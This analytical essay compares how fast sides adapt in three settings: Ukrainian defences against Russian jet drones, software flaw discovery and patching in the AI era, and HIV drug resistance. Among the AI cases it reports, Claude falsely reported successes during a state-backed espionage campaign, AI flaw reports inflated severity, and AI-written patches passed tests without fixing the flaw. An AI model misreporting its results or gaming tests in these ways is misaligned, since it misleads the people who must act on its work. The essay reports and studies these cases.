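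Feedback delay slowed Ukraine more than failure to notice the threat did. Eight Ukrainian companies had said during the previous winter that their interceptors were ready for jet-powered drones, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Combat shows speed alone can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones*. The companies could not find out they were wrong until Russia sent enough of these drones to test the interceptors in combat. Harasym and colleagues also blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the change.

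The remaining work involved much more than software. The fastest existing interceptors were too slow, typically reaching 300 to 400 kilometres an hour, and one of the new models needed a cooling system to keep its batteries from overheating. Manufacturers were training AI to help guide the interceptors, and Ukrainian air defences already used AI to help steer incoming drones into narrow corridors. Faster computers could improve the guidance, but manufacturers would still have to build thousands of airframes, and every crew would still need practice in flying them.

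Russia seems to have been better at this stage. Mukhina (2026) quotes a Ukrainian military spokesperson as saying, "Credit to the Russians, they know how to scale". Harasym and colleagues report that Russia's drone factory at Alabuga, in Tatarstan, expanded by 340 hectares over the year, and that a Chinese state-owned company supplied 46 tonnes of material for making carbon fibre. Russia raised its monthly launches of jets about fivefold between June and July. It must have started preparing well before Ukraine's success in May, so an increase this soon afterwards does not mean that Russia invented and produced a new weapon in a few weeks.

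The usual picture of an inventive Ukraine and a massive, slow Russia is therefore only partly right. Ukraine is also good at production. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes much of Ukraine's success early in 2026 to expanded drone operations, and reports that manufacturers cut the share of Ukrainian drones that relied on Chinese components from nearly all to around 38% by 2025. With the jets, though, Russia reached mass production first, and Ukraine's cities suffered while Ukrainian factories caught up.

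Russia kept changing its drones in the meantime. By 2 November it was also using jet-powered versions of two other models, though Ukrainian troops were already intercepting them, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Begins Using BM-35 and BM-70 Jet-Powered UAVs* (2026). Later that month, the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, warned that some jet drones might be able to make their final approach silently, evading sensors that listen for engines. Vivdych's *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past* (2026) reports this warning and an official denial of a rumour that the drones had an extra electric motor. If a countermeasure takes six months to reach every unit, the drones may change several times before it arrives.

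### Numbers, money and foreign help

Between September and late November, Ukraine roughly halved the share of Russia's jet Shaheds that got through its defences, but the number that got through fell by much less. The table compares Zelensky's figure of 2,730 launches in September with a week in late November when 255 got through, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). Zelensky announced his total before September was over, so it is assumed to cover the first 26 days of the month.

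| Period in 2026 | Jets launched per day | Share shot down | Jets not shot down per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of September | 105 | 55% | 47 |
| One week in late November | 158 | 77% | 36 |

If Ukraine had still been stopping only 55% in that November week, about 71 jets a day would have got through. Its adaptation therefore prevented around half the strikes, though Russia made up for much of the loss by launching more. Honcharuk accepts that a slower side can still compensate with greater numbers. According to Zelensky, internal Russian documents show plans to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jet drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*).

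The defender can also run out of money. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, observes that the jet-powered drones threaten the cheap layer of defence beneath Ukraine's missile defences, though they do not beat the missile defences themselves. Without the cheap layer, Ukraine would have to fire missiles at every drone, which it cannot afford.

Foreign equipment explains a good part of the recovery. Drapatyi said that F-16 fighters supplied by Ukraine's allies shoot down 40% of the jets. He may have meant 40% of all jets launched or 40% of those that Ukraine brings down. Either way, the other defences shoot down only 40 to 48 of every 100 jets launched, although without the F-16s they would probably catch some of the jets that the F-16s now shoot down. The F-16 was designed in the 1970s, so this part of Ukraine's response used an old weapon in a new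 way. It also depends on air-to-air missiles, and Drapatyi said that their supply was a problem.

Ukraine relies on foreign communications too. Its forces had trouble with Starshield, the military version of the American Starlink satellite network, between 14 and 24 October. ISW found that the share of jets intercepted fell from 77% to about 74%, as Karpiak reported for Radio Svoboda. A drop that small could be ordinary variation between attacks. ISW's figures for that month are also well above the General Staff's, so they are more useful for comparing weeks than for judging how many jets got through.

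### Whether the faster side gained ground

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days in February 2026 and continued to advance during the spring, after a year of Russian gains. The council's article attributes this largely to drones, especially those that strike 30 to 100 kilometres behind the front and disrupt Russian supplies and communications. But 78 square miles is far less than 1% of the land Russia occupied, and the article describes the front as fluid.

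The article appeared in June, just as the jets began to arrive in large numbers. The United Nations counted 95% more Ukrainian civilian deaths in October 2026 than in October 2025, and 2026 became the deadliest year for civilians since 2022. Ballistic missiles contributed to the increase, so the jets alone do not account for it. Still, Ukraine did better on one front of the war and worse on another in the same year, and neither side's advantage settled the conflict.

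Honcharuk supports his view of speed by pointing out that Ukraine's drone force has about 2.5% of the country's military personnel but accounted for roughly a third of Russian losses over the past year. The force also has a large share of Ukraine's drones, and the Council on Foreign Relations estimates that drones cause 75–85% of casualties near the front. A slower organisation with the same drones might have done nearly as well. Nobody can check this, because Ukraine had no equally equipped force that kept its old methods.

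The same difficulty affects any attempt to learn about speed from one war. Ukraine and Russia differ in population, industry, allies and willingness to accept losses, and all of these affect the result along with how fast each side adapts. A researcher would need many wars, with response lags measured the same way in each, to isolate the effect of speed. Even then, an opponent that devised its answers in minutes would lie far outside the range of the data, because the lags in these wars were mostly weeks, months or years and both sides were human institutions.

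Burke mentions an exercise that comes closer to a comparison, in which a battalion of Ukrainian drone operators nearly wiped out an American armoured brigade at Hohenfels in Germany. The Ukrainians had spent years adapting to a war the Americans had only watched, so the result suggests how badly a well-equipped army can do against methods it has not yet learned to counter. However, Ukrainian officers also told Burke that drones still play a supporting role to ground troops and armoured vehicles, and one said that "artillery works all the time". Because the defeat came in an exercise, the American brigade survived and could use what it had learned.

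## Security records: software flaws, exploits and patches

Computer security has left many more dated records of moves and counter-moves than any war. Companies and government agencies list software flaws, the attacks that exploit them, and the patches that fix them. In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) reports that the main public catalogue grew by more than 100,000 flaws during the year. The records also cover the period when both attackers and defenders began using AI.

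### From a flaw to an installed fix

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's makers did not intend, such as reading private files. An exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw. A patch is a change to the program that corrects a flaw.

| Stage | What happens | Who controls how long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Somebody finds the flaw | Whoever is searching: the maker, an outside researcher or an attacker |
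| Report and check | The finder tells the maker, who confirms that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is | The finder and the maker's staff |
| Patch | Programmers correct the code and test it | The maker |
| Publication | The maker releases the patch, and the flaw gets a public record, called a CVE | The maker and the finder, usually under an agreed deadline |
| Exploitation | Attackers build an exploit and use it | The attackers |
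| Installation | Each owner tests the patch and installs it | Thousands or millions of separate owners |

Attackers can begin exploiting a flaw at any time after its discovery, and in a zero-day attack they begin before the maker knows about it. Researchers who find a flaw usually keep the details private for a while to make this less likely. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update by the AI company Anthropic on its search for flaws, researchers conventionally publish the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after the patch if the patch comes first.

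Once a patch is released, defenders have a fix, but it protects only the computers whose owners install it. Unlike the defender in the game FlipIt, who can retake control with one move, a software maker has to persuade every customer to act. Publication also helps attackers, who learn from it that every unpatched computer has a weakness.

### How quickly attackers exploit flaws

Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, measures the time from a patch's release to the first known exploitation. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) gives later averages of 44 days for 2020, 32 for 2021–22, five for 2023 and minus one for 2024. Mandiant's estimate for 2025 was minus seven days (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*).

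The average can be negative because attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before a patch exists. Suppose they exploit ten flaws, nine of them three days after the patch and the tenth 97 days before it. The mean is

(9 × 3 − 97) / 10 = −7 days,

although in nine cases out of ten the owners had three days to install the patch. The median, or middle value, is three days. A mean of minus seven therefore does not tell an owner how much time to expect. It could reflect a large number of zero-days or a few that went unnoticed for months. Kutscher, who heads Mandiant's consulting business, takes it to mean that exploitation routinely begins before a patch is out.

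Two other security companies, Rapid7 and VulnCheck, publish figures that look very different. Rapid7 uses a catalogue of exploited flaws kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The table combines the Mandiant averages with those in Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* and VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026).

| Company | Start of the interval | End of the interval | Earlier figure | Later figure |
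|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Release of the patch | First known exploitation | Mean 63 days (2018) | Mean −7 days (2025) |
| Rapid7 | Publication of the flaw | Entry in CISA's catalogue | Median 8.5 days, mean 61 (2024) | Median 5 days, mean 28.5 (2025) |
| VulnCheck | Publication of the flaw | First evidence of exploitation | Median 120 days (2025) | Median 80 days (first half of 2026) |

Rapid7's interval is unlikely to be negative, because CISA does not normally list a flaw before it has a public record. A zero-day that attackers used for three months counts as about minus 90 days in Mandiant's measure, but as about zero in Rapid7's if CISA lists it immediately. Rapid7's mean is nearly six times its median because a few flaws took much longer than the rest to reach CISA's catalogue.

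The companies also count different flaws. Rapid7 (2026) concentrates on serious, newly published flaws. A flaw published in December can enter that year's figures only if attackers use it within weeks, which makes the typical time look short. VulnCheck includes any flaw whose first evidence of exploitation appeared during the period, even if the flaw had been public for years, so its typical time is much longer.

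All three sets of figures have been falling, so attackers have almost certainly become faster. However, the zero-day share has not risen steadily. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) found that 29% of the flaws exploited in 2025 were attacked on or before the day of publication, up from 23.6% in 2024. Garrity put the share for the first half of 2026 at 23.4%, about the same as in 2024.

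Google's figures for 2026 suggest that the recent acceleration came more from attacks on already known flaws than from zero-days. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that exploited flaws rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month between January and August 2026, while zero-days rose from 8 to 11. Subtracting the zero-days from the total shows that exploited flaws that were already known rose from about 2.5 a month to 7. Owners who installed the patches quickly enough would have been safe from attacks on those flaws.

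### What these averages leave out

Only exploited flaws have a time to exploit. Garrity counted 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of all flaws published in those months. As far as anyone knows, attackers have never exploited the great majority of flaws. An agency that thought "minus seven days" described the average flaw would treat every flaw as an emergency and soon run out of staff.

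The averages also miss attacks that nobody has noticed. Kutscher reports that intruders typically went undetected for 122 days in cases of espionage and of North Korean workers hired under false identities. Some exploited flaws will therefore enter the records late or never. The official lists also have large gaps. VulnCheck runs vulnerable computers as decoys, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against them, only 12 of which CISA had listed.

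Most break-ins do not begin with a software flaw. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, exploits were the most common way in, but they accounted for only 32% of intrusions. Others began with a deceptive phone call or with access left over from an earlier break-in, which faster patching would not have stopped.

Criminal groups often specialise, so that one breaks in and then passes its access to another. Mandiant found that the median time between these two steps fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The groups had begun to prepare the handover in advance. A defender who needed an hour to react to the first alarm was now too slow, but the 22-second figure does not measure how long the groups took to change their methods.

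### How slowly owners install patches

Organisations have become slower to fix software flaws even as attackers have become faster at exploiting them. Paubox, an email security company, reports that in 2025 organisations completely fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix one completely rose to 43 days. That figure presumably covers only completely fixed flaws, since three-quarters remained open. In October 2026 the credit-rating firm Moody's put the typical time to fix an exploited flaw at three months.

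Attackers were already using these flaws, so organisations should have fixed them first. One reason for the delay is that there were more flaws to fix. *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (scaveza, 2026), a summary written for the security company Tenable, notes a significant increase in the number from CISA's catalogue that organisations had to deal with. Tenable supplied some of the data for Verizon's report and sells tools for managing flaws, but the delay and the increase also appear in figures from companies that had no part in the report.

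The gap between 43 days and Rapid7's five is only approximate, because the two intervals may not start on the same day and they cover different flaws and organisations. But even if the true gap were half as long, attackers would have weeks to use a publicly known flaw that its maker had already fixed.

### AI that finds and repairs flaws

In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest between programs that find and repair software flaws without human help. Seven teams' programs searched widely used software in which the organisers had planted flaws. They found 54 of these and patched 43. DARPA reported an average time of 45 minutes and an average cost per task of about $152. The programs also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

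By the following spring, flaws had become so easy to find that the people who deal with them were overwhelmed. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Within about a month, Anthropic and the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

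Anthropic also searched for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Its maintainers, the programmers who look after the code, are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what has happened to the flaws it found. The table shows the count on 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
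| Candidates that the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers, some without review | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

The first and largest drop is at review. Seven months after the project began, security firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidate flaws. A reviewer has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report that a maintainer can use. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

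Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a bleaker count by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck. Anthropic's public ledger lists each flaw's status. Garrity found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that maintainers had received but that were not marked as fixed. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he adds that the number marked as fixed had risen by only 15 since early September, while Anthropic had found almost 12,000 more candidate flaws.

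The figures of 217 and 629 both come from Anthropic. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the larger one includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. It is the better measure of how many flaws have been fixed. In September it stood at 421 (Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026), so maintainers patched 208 flaws, not 15, in about two months. Even on this count, Claude found 57 new candidates for every flaw that maintainers patched.

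Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data on flaws and has a commercial reason to be critical. He has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects from his own, much smaller search, and maintainers have fixed 80% of those flaws. He attributes that rate to checking each flaw thoroughly before reporting it, which takes time and limits how many he can report.

### The people who receive the reports

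Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program built into a huge number of other products. Anthropic sent him 45 reports in the autumn of 2026. Poireault writes that by early November Stenberg had worked through 34 of them, of which 19 described no vulnerability and six described real but minor ones. A person may need hours to disprove a false report that a machine wrote in very little time.

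The ratings also cause extra work. According to Garrity, Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws in the September ledger as critical or high, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same flaws that severely. If nearly every flaw is rated urgent, the rating no longer helps a maintainer decide what to fix first. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly to give them time to design patches.

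According to Anthropic's figures from May, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average covers only the 75 of 530 such flaws that had a patch by then, so it leaves out the slow cases and has probably risen since.

Companies fix flaws in their own programs much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of a separate Anthropic tool used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to these companies correcting their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a careful exchange of private reports. The comparison is loose because the flaws differed and the companies chose what to count. Still, AI of roughly the same ability led to hundreds of repairs in one setting and a long queue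 in another, so the pace depended heavily on who had to act on its findings.

AI could clear the queue by writing the patches as well. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password company 1Password tested this on six serious, complicated flaws. They asked two leading models of spring 2026 for patches, varying how much help they gave and how accurate the instructions were. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change anything else. Few patches succeeded, and many blocked only some of the ways of exploiting the flaw or passed the tests without correcting the underlying mistake.

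This result is worse than DARPA's, partly because the test was harder. Mierczuk and colleagues picked difficult flaws and sometimes gave the models misleading information. Newer models would probably do better. Even so, a patch that only looks right can be worse than none, since the owner stops worrying about the flaw. Somebody has to check each patch, so the work moves from writing patches to reviewing them. The KataGo researchers met a similar problem when training against one version of an attack left the program vulnerable to the next.

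### AI in attacks

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about thirty organisations. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80–90% of the work and that people had stepped in only for a few important decisions. Claude sometimes reported successes it had not had, and checking these slowed the attackers, just as false reports from AI have slowed the maintainers of open-source software. But the attackers could ignore a doubtful result and move on to another target, while a maintainer who ignores a report may leave a real flaw in place.

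Criminals were using AI to find software flaws by 2026. In May of that year, Google described a criminal group that had used AI to help build an exploit and planned to use it on a large scale. The Next Web reports that Google's researchers discovered the plan in time and worked with the software's maker, and the mass attack never took place.

Defenders who discover a flaw can start a race with attackers and lose it on some systems, as happened with software from the company BeyondTrust. An AI agent built by a security firm found the flaw, and its details became public in February 2026. Within four days Google saw one group of attackers using it, and within a week five more groups were doing so, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. The attackers stole data and installed malware. Google's analysts think attackers may now be using AI more to turn published flaws into working exploits than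 to find new flaws. They infer this from the pattern of attacks, but faster human attackers could produce the same pattern.

Despite these cases, Mandiant did not regard AI as the cause of the breaches it investigated in 2025. Kutscher attributes the vast majority to ordinary human and organisational failures. The average time to exploit had already fallen from 63 days to five by 2023, before AI could do much of this work, so AI cannot explain most of the long decline.

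### More flaws, and a smaller share exploited

Exploited flaws have not so far multiplied along with published ones, as they should have if faster attackers were overwhelming defenders. In November 2026 the French technology site Clubic reported, from VulnCheck's data, that recorded flaws had already reached more than twice the 2025 total, while the share that attackers exploited had stayed near 1.4%. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) put the share at 1.9% a year earlier, and Garrity had measured a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023.

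Flaws that AI discovers do not seem unusually useful to attackers. Garrity identified 1,061 flaws discovered with AI's help and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. By November he had counted 442 published flaws whose discovery was credited to Anthropic, two of which attackers had exploited.

The falling share of flaws that are exploited is weaker evidence than it appears, because it also depends on how many flaws researchers publish. If attackers exploit 500 flaws in six months, the share is 2% when researchers publish 25,000 flaws in that time and 1% when they publish 50,000, but the attackers do just as much harm. Even a steady share means more exploited flaws as the total grows. At 1.4%, 100,000 published flaws would include about 1,400 exploited ones, compared with the 884 that VulnCheck counted in 2025.

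The number of exploited flaws is therefore a better measure, though estimates of its growth vary by source. Garrity found 10% more in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while published flaws rose by 45%. Rapid7 (2026) found that newly exploited flaws rose by up to 40% between the second quarter of 2025 and the same quarter of 2026, while serious published flaws doubled. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reports a rise of about 70% in the monthly average of exploited flaws. Google's total of 141 for eight months covers flaws that were both published and exploited in that time. VulnCheck's total is several times larger and includes many older flaws and many in small website add-ons.

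Changes in record-keeping also affect these totals. Garrity links the growth in exploited flaws since 2024 to security firms that began registering flaws in add-ons for WordPress, a program for building websites. Epoch AI, a research group, limited its analysis to 21 major organisations to avoid unreliable reports. It considers AI almost certainly responsible for some, but not necessarily all, of the recent surge in published flaws.

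Attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after it is published, so many of the flaws published in 2026 have not had time to cause harm. Garrity found about 200 flaws that attackers had exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of the year, similar to the counts for 2024 and 2025. That makes a sudden defeat for defenders unlikely, but it does not rule out a slow one. In these counts, a flaw that let attackers into one company also counts the same as one that let them into ten thousand.

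### Outages from hurried patches

Defenders can respond faster by testing less, but a faulty patch can shut down the system it was meant to protect. In mid-November 2026, failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. Office workers lost their email, bank customers faced delays, and aircraft stayed on the ground for hours.

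*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes failures that seemed to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. The director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's failure on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Microsoft partly blamed a failed server upgrade and said AI was not the cause. The government saw no sign that the failures were connected or that attackers had caused them. *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026) argues that hurried patching caused several of the failures and predicts many more.

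Only the NSA's case has an official explanation of this kind, and a cluster of failures can occur by chance, so the week as a whole is poor evidence that faster patching brings down systems. But installing more patches can cause more failures even if an organisation tests each patch as thoroughly as before. If one patch in a thousand breaks something important, an organisation that installs 200 patches a year can expect such a failure once in five years, and one that installs 1,000 can expect one every year. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a maker of security products, contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

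An attacker could exploit this without finding a usable flaw, by making defenders believe they had to act at once. Boyd similarly told his students to overload an opponent with demands. No such case appears among the November outages, in which defenders overloaded themselves with flaws their own side had discovered.

It also takes time to find out whether a patch causes problems. A hospital can test a patch on a copy of its computer system, but the copy may lack an old machine that the patch would stop from working. Many organisations therefore install a patch on a few computers first and wait to see if anything fails, which leaves the rest vulnerable to attack in the meantime.

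### CISA's three-day deadline

On 10 June 2026 CISA directed American civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws sooner and allowed them to postpone the others. CISA (2026) presented the directive as a way to focus agencies' efforts where the risk is greatest. Agencies consider whether the affected system is open to the public internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue of exploited flaws, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them.

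Security Boulevard's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some vulnerabilities within 3 days* (2026) reports that agencies must fix a flaw within 72 hours if it meets three of the four criteria. *CISA directive highlights risk based vulnerability management*, from the law firm Wiley, explains that an agency must also investigate whether attackers have already used such a flaw against it. Without that investigation, the agency might install the patch and leave an intruder in its systems.

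The directive requires less work overall. Paubox reports that when CISA analysed the flaws at one large agency, only 1% fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait until the agency's next system upgrade. An institution that cannot work faster can still respond faster to the most dangerous threats by postponing the rest. The risk is that attackers will turn to the postponed flaws, particularly if AI makes it easier to combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

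The three-day deadline is far shorter than the 43-day median, but it can only be met if a patch or some other protection already exists. It cannot help against a zero-day before the software's maker has responded. Agencies have 180 days under the directive, until 7 December 2026, to adopt the new timetable, so it is too early to know how many will keep to it.

### The slowest step

For open-source software, the longest queue is for human review. Thousands of candidate flaws have waited months for somebody to check them, and maintainers have patched about an eighth of those they received. For software in general, installation takes longest. Maintainers needed two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and organisations needed 43 days to fix an exploited one. These figures come from different groups of flaws, but they add up to roughly 57 days. The total would fall to 43 days if AI wrote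 and tested every patch instantly, or to 17 if every owner instead installed patches in three days.

Automation can shorten installation too. Browsers and phones already update themselves, and a company that runs its software on its own servers can patch it for all its customers at once. Installation is slow mostly where owners are afraid of breaking something, do not know which machines are affected, or have old equipment. Better AI would help more with identifying the affected machines than with the other two problems.

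### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Attackers need only one unpatched computer, and an exploit that fails on half its targets is still useful to them. Defenders have to protect every computer, and a patch that breaks half of those it reaches is a disaster. Attackers therefore have little reason to wait for tests, committees or customers, and AI can speed up almost everything they do. AI can also lead defenders to publish flaws faster than owners can install patches, which gives attackers more known flaws to exploit. The BeyondTrust case followed this pattern, as does the growth in attacks on known flaws in Google's figures.

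Defenders can search their own code before anyone else sees it. If a company removes a flaw before selling a program, the flaw never has to be published and no customer has to install a patch for it, so the attackers' speed doesn't matter. Defenders also chose who got Mythos Preview first. Garrity scorns much of what Anthropic has said about Glasswing, but thinks that giving defenders advanced models is more likely to help them than to help attackers. Anthropic expects software to become far safer in the long run, but calls the present period risky because people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly. Anthropic and Garrity both sell products to defenders, but the argument that defenders have an advantage does not depend on their opinions.

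Whether defenders can get ahead of attackers depends heavily on how many serious flaws there are. If a well-searched program has only a few hundred, defenders with AI can remove nearly all of them, and even a faster attacker will find nothing to use. If each new version introduces as many flaws as the last search removed, there will always be more for both sides to find. Mozilla's 271 repairs are consistent with either possibility. A better test would be whether equally thorough searches of later versions find fewer flaws.

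At present, AI probably helps defenders more when one company writes the software, runs it and can update every copy, as with a browser or an online service. It probably helps attackers more when each owner must install the patch, as with the office routers and security devices that sit between a private network and the internet. Such devices accounted for 14% of the flaws that Google saw attackers exploit in the first eight months of 2026. Both sides in these contests were people using AI, so the records are a comparison of fast and slow organisations with similar tools. Their difference in speed came less from the quality of the AI than from how many other people had to approve, check or install something before the AI's work took effect.

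## Medicine, drug law and stock markets: slow institutions against faster opponents

The attackers and defenders in the software records used similar tools, and their speeds differed by days or weeks. Medicine, drug law and financial regulation have faced much larger gaps. HIV can become resistant to a drug within weeks, while a new drug takes years to develop. Chemists can alter a drug faster than governments can ban it. Trading programs act within millionths of a second, and regulators need months to work out what happened. The institutions did well in some of these contests and badly in others, but they seldom did well by becoming faster.

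### Why single HIV drugs failed

HIV multiplies by entering a cell and copying its genes into DNA. According to *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection*, the copying goes wrong about three times in every 100,000 letters of genetic code. In 1996 the theoretical biologist Alan Perelson and colleagues estimated that an untreated patient produces around 10 billion new viruses a day. At that rate, a given single mutation arises about

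10,000,000,000 × (3/100,000) = 300,000 times a day.

Three given mutations arise together in the same virus about

10,000,000,000 × (3/100,000)³ = 0.00027 times a day,

or once in ten years.

Other estimates of the daily total are lower. *The Determination of HIV-1 RT Mutation Rate* gives one billion viruses a day, and *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection* gives 100 million newly infected cells. The number of infected cells is the most relevant, because copying errors happen when a virus infects a cell, and most viruses never infect one.

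| Daily total | One given mutation | Two given mutations together | Three given mutations together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion viruses | 300,000 times a day | 9 times a day | Once in 10 years |
| 1 billion viruses | 30,000 times a day | About once a day | Once in 100 years |
| 100 million infected cells | 3,000 times a day | Once in 11 days | Once in 1,000 years |

These figures are rough. Only some of the possible errors at a given place in the code cause resistance, which makes resistant viruses rarer than the table shows. Two resistant strains can also exchange genes and produce a virus that resists both drugs, which makes double resistance more common.

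The first HIV drugs failed quickly because resistance evolved in nearly all patients within six months, and sometimes within weeks (Feder, Harper and colleagues, 2021, *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance*). A single mutation was often enough, so resistant viruses had probably existed in most patients before the first dose, and the drug then removed their competitors. Doctors could not prevent this by giving each new drug on its own as it became available, because the virus would again need only one mutation, and each possible mutation arises thousands of times a day.

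### Three drugs at once

In 1995 doctors began to give HIV patients three drugs together. In theory, each drug alone is strong enough that an infected cell leads to fewer than one new infected cell on average, so the infection shrinks. A virus that resists one drug still faces the other two and dies out before it can acquire a second mutation, so it needs all three mutations at once to escape. The treatment turned a fatal disease into a chronic one, although drug developers had not become any faster.

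Resistance still evolved more often than this theory predicts. Feder and colleagues re-examined a trial in which 327 patients took an early three-drug combination. Within two years, doctors found resistant viruses in 79 of them, or 24%. The virus resisted only one drug in 35 of those patients, two in 36, and all three in eight. Under this theory, viruses resistant to only one drug should not have been able to spread. The viruses also nearly always became resistant to lamivudine first.

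Feder and colleagues consider two explanations, both involving uneven drug levels. Some drugs leave the body sooner than others after a missed dose, and some do not reach every tissue equally well. At some times or in some places, the virus may therefore face only one effective drug and need only one mutation to resist it. It can then acquire the next mutation when the second drug runs low.

*Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV* proposes another reason the combination works. One mutation may be enough for the virus to grow again, but three drugs reduce the number of viruses so much that the mutation rarely arises. Suppose treatment cuts the number of newly infected cells from 100 million a day to 100. A mutation that used to arise 3,000 times a day would then arise about once a year.

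Three-drug treatment slows HIV's adaptation without ending it. Feder and colleagues reanalysed published data on 2,692 people in British Columbia who started this treatment between 1996 and 2005. The patients' yearly risk of drug resistance fell after the first year but was still above zero after five years or more.

### Why vaccines outlast most drugs

Pathogens commonly evolve resistance to drugs but rarely to vaccines. In *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, Kennedy and Read (2017) point out that six years after penicillin was introduced, most samples of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in British hospitals were resistant to it. Most human vaccines have kept working for decades, and some for more than a century. Smallpox disappeared without ever producing a strain that could spread among vaccinated people.

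Kennedy and Read attribute this to two differences. First, patients usually take a drug after they fall ill, when their bodies already contain a huge and varied population of the pathogen. A vaccine prepares the body in advance, so the pathogen has little chance to multiply and mutate. In monkeys, measles vaccination cut the amount of virus at least a thousandfold. Second, a drug often blocks one chemical step, while a vaccine teaches the immune system to attack many parts of the pathogen. After a tetanus booster, a healthy person has about 100 distinct antibodies against the toxin. The antibodies also differ from person to person, so a mutation that helps a pathogen in one body may not help it in the next.

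The HIV drug zidovudine shows how much timing can matter. When infected patients took it alone, the virus routinely became resistant. But health workers who took it just after exposure to the virus were one-fifth as likely to become infected as those who did not. The workers had also received much less virus than a chronically ill patient carries, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

Known cases of vaccine resistance fit Kennedy and Read's explanation. The hepatitis B vaccine works almost entirely through one small target, which a single mutation can alter. Vaccines against Marek's disease kept chickens healthy but did not stop them from catching and spreading the virus, which evolved to overcome two generations of vaccine. Kennedy and Read knew about these failures when they proposed their explanation, so predicting which current vaccines will fail next would be a stronger test.

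Influenza is a harder case because medicine has to keep up with a virus that continually changes the parts antibodies recognise. The virus would do so even if nobody were vaccinated, because people who recover also become immune. Health authorities therefore have to update the vaccine regularly. They choose the strains months before winter to give manufacturers time to produce the doses, and the virus may change again in the meantime, so the protection is less reliable.

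Resistance to antibiotics is even harder to prevent. Combinations of drugs have greatly improved the treatment of tuberculosis. But in many bacteria, unlike in HIV, a single genetic change can confer resistance to several classes of drug, so one change may be enough to defeat a three-drug combination.

### Making the opponent adapt slowly

Three-drug treatment works partly because a half-finished adaptation is useless to the virus. *Defensive complexity in antagonistic coevolution* (Chastain, Antia and Bergstrom, 2012) models a defender who uses this principle deliberately. Bergstrom had earlier helped develop the Red King model, in which the slower-evolving species can gain more from a partnership.

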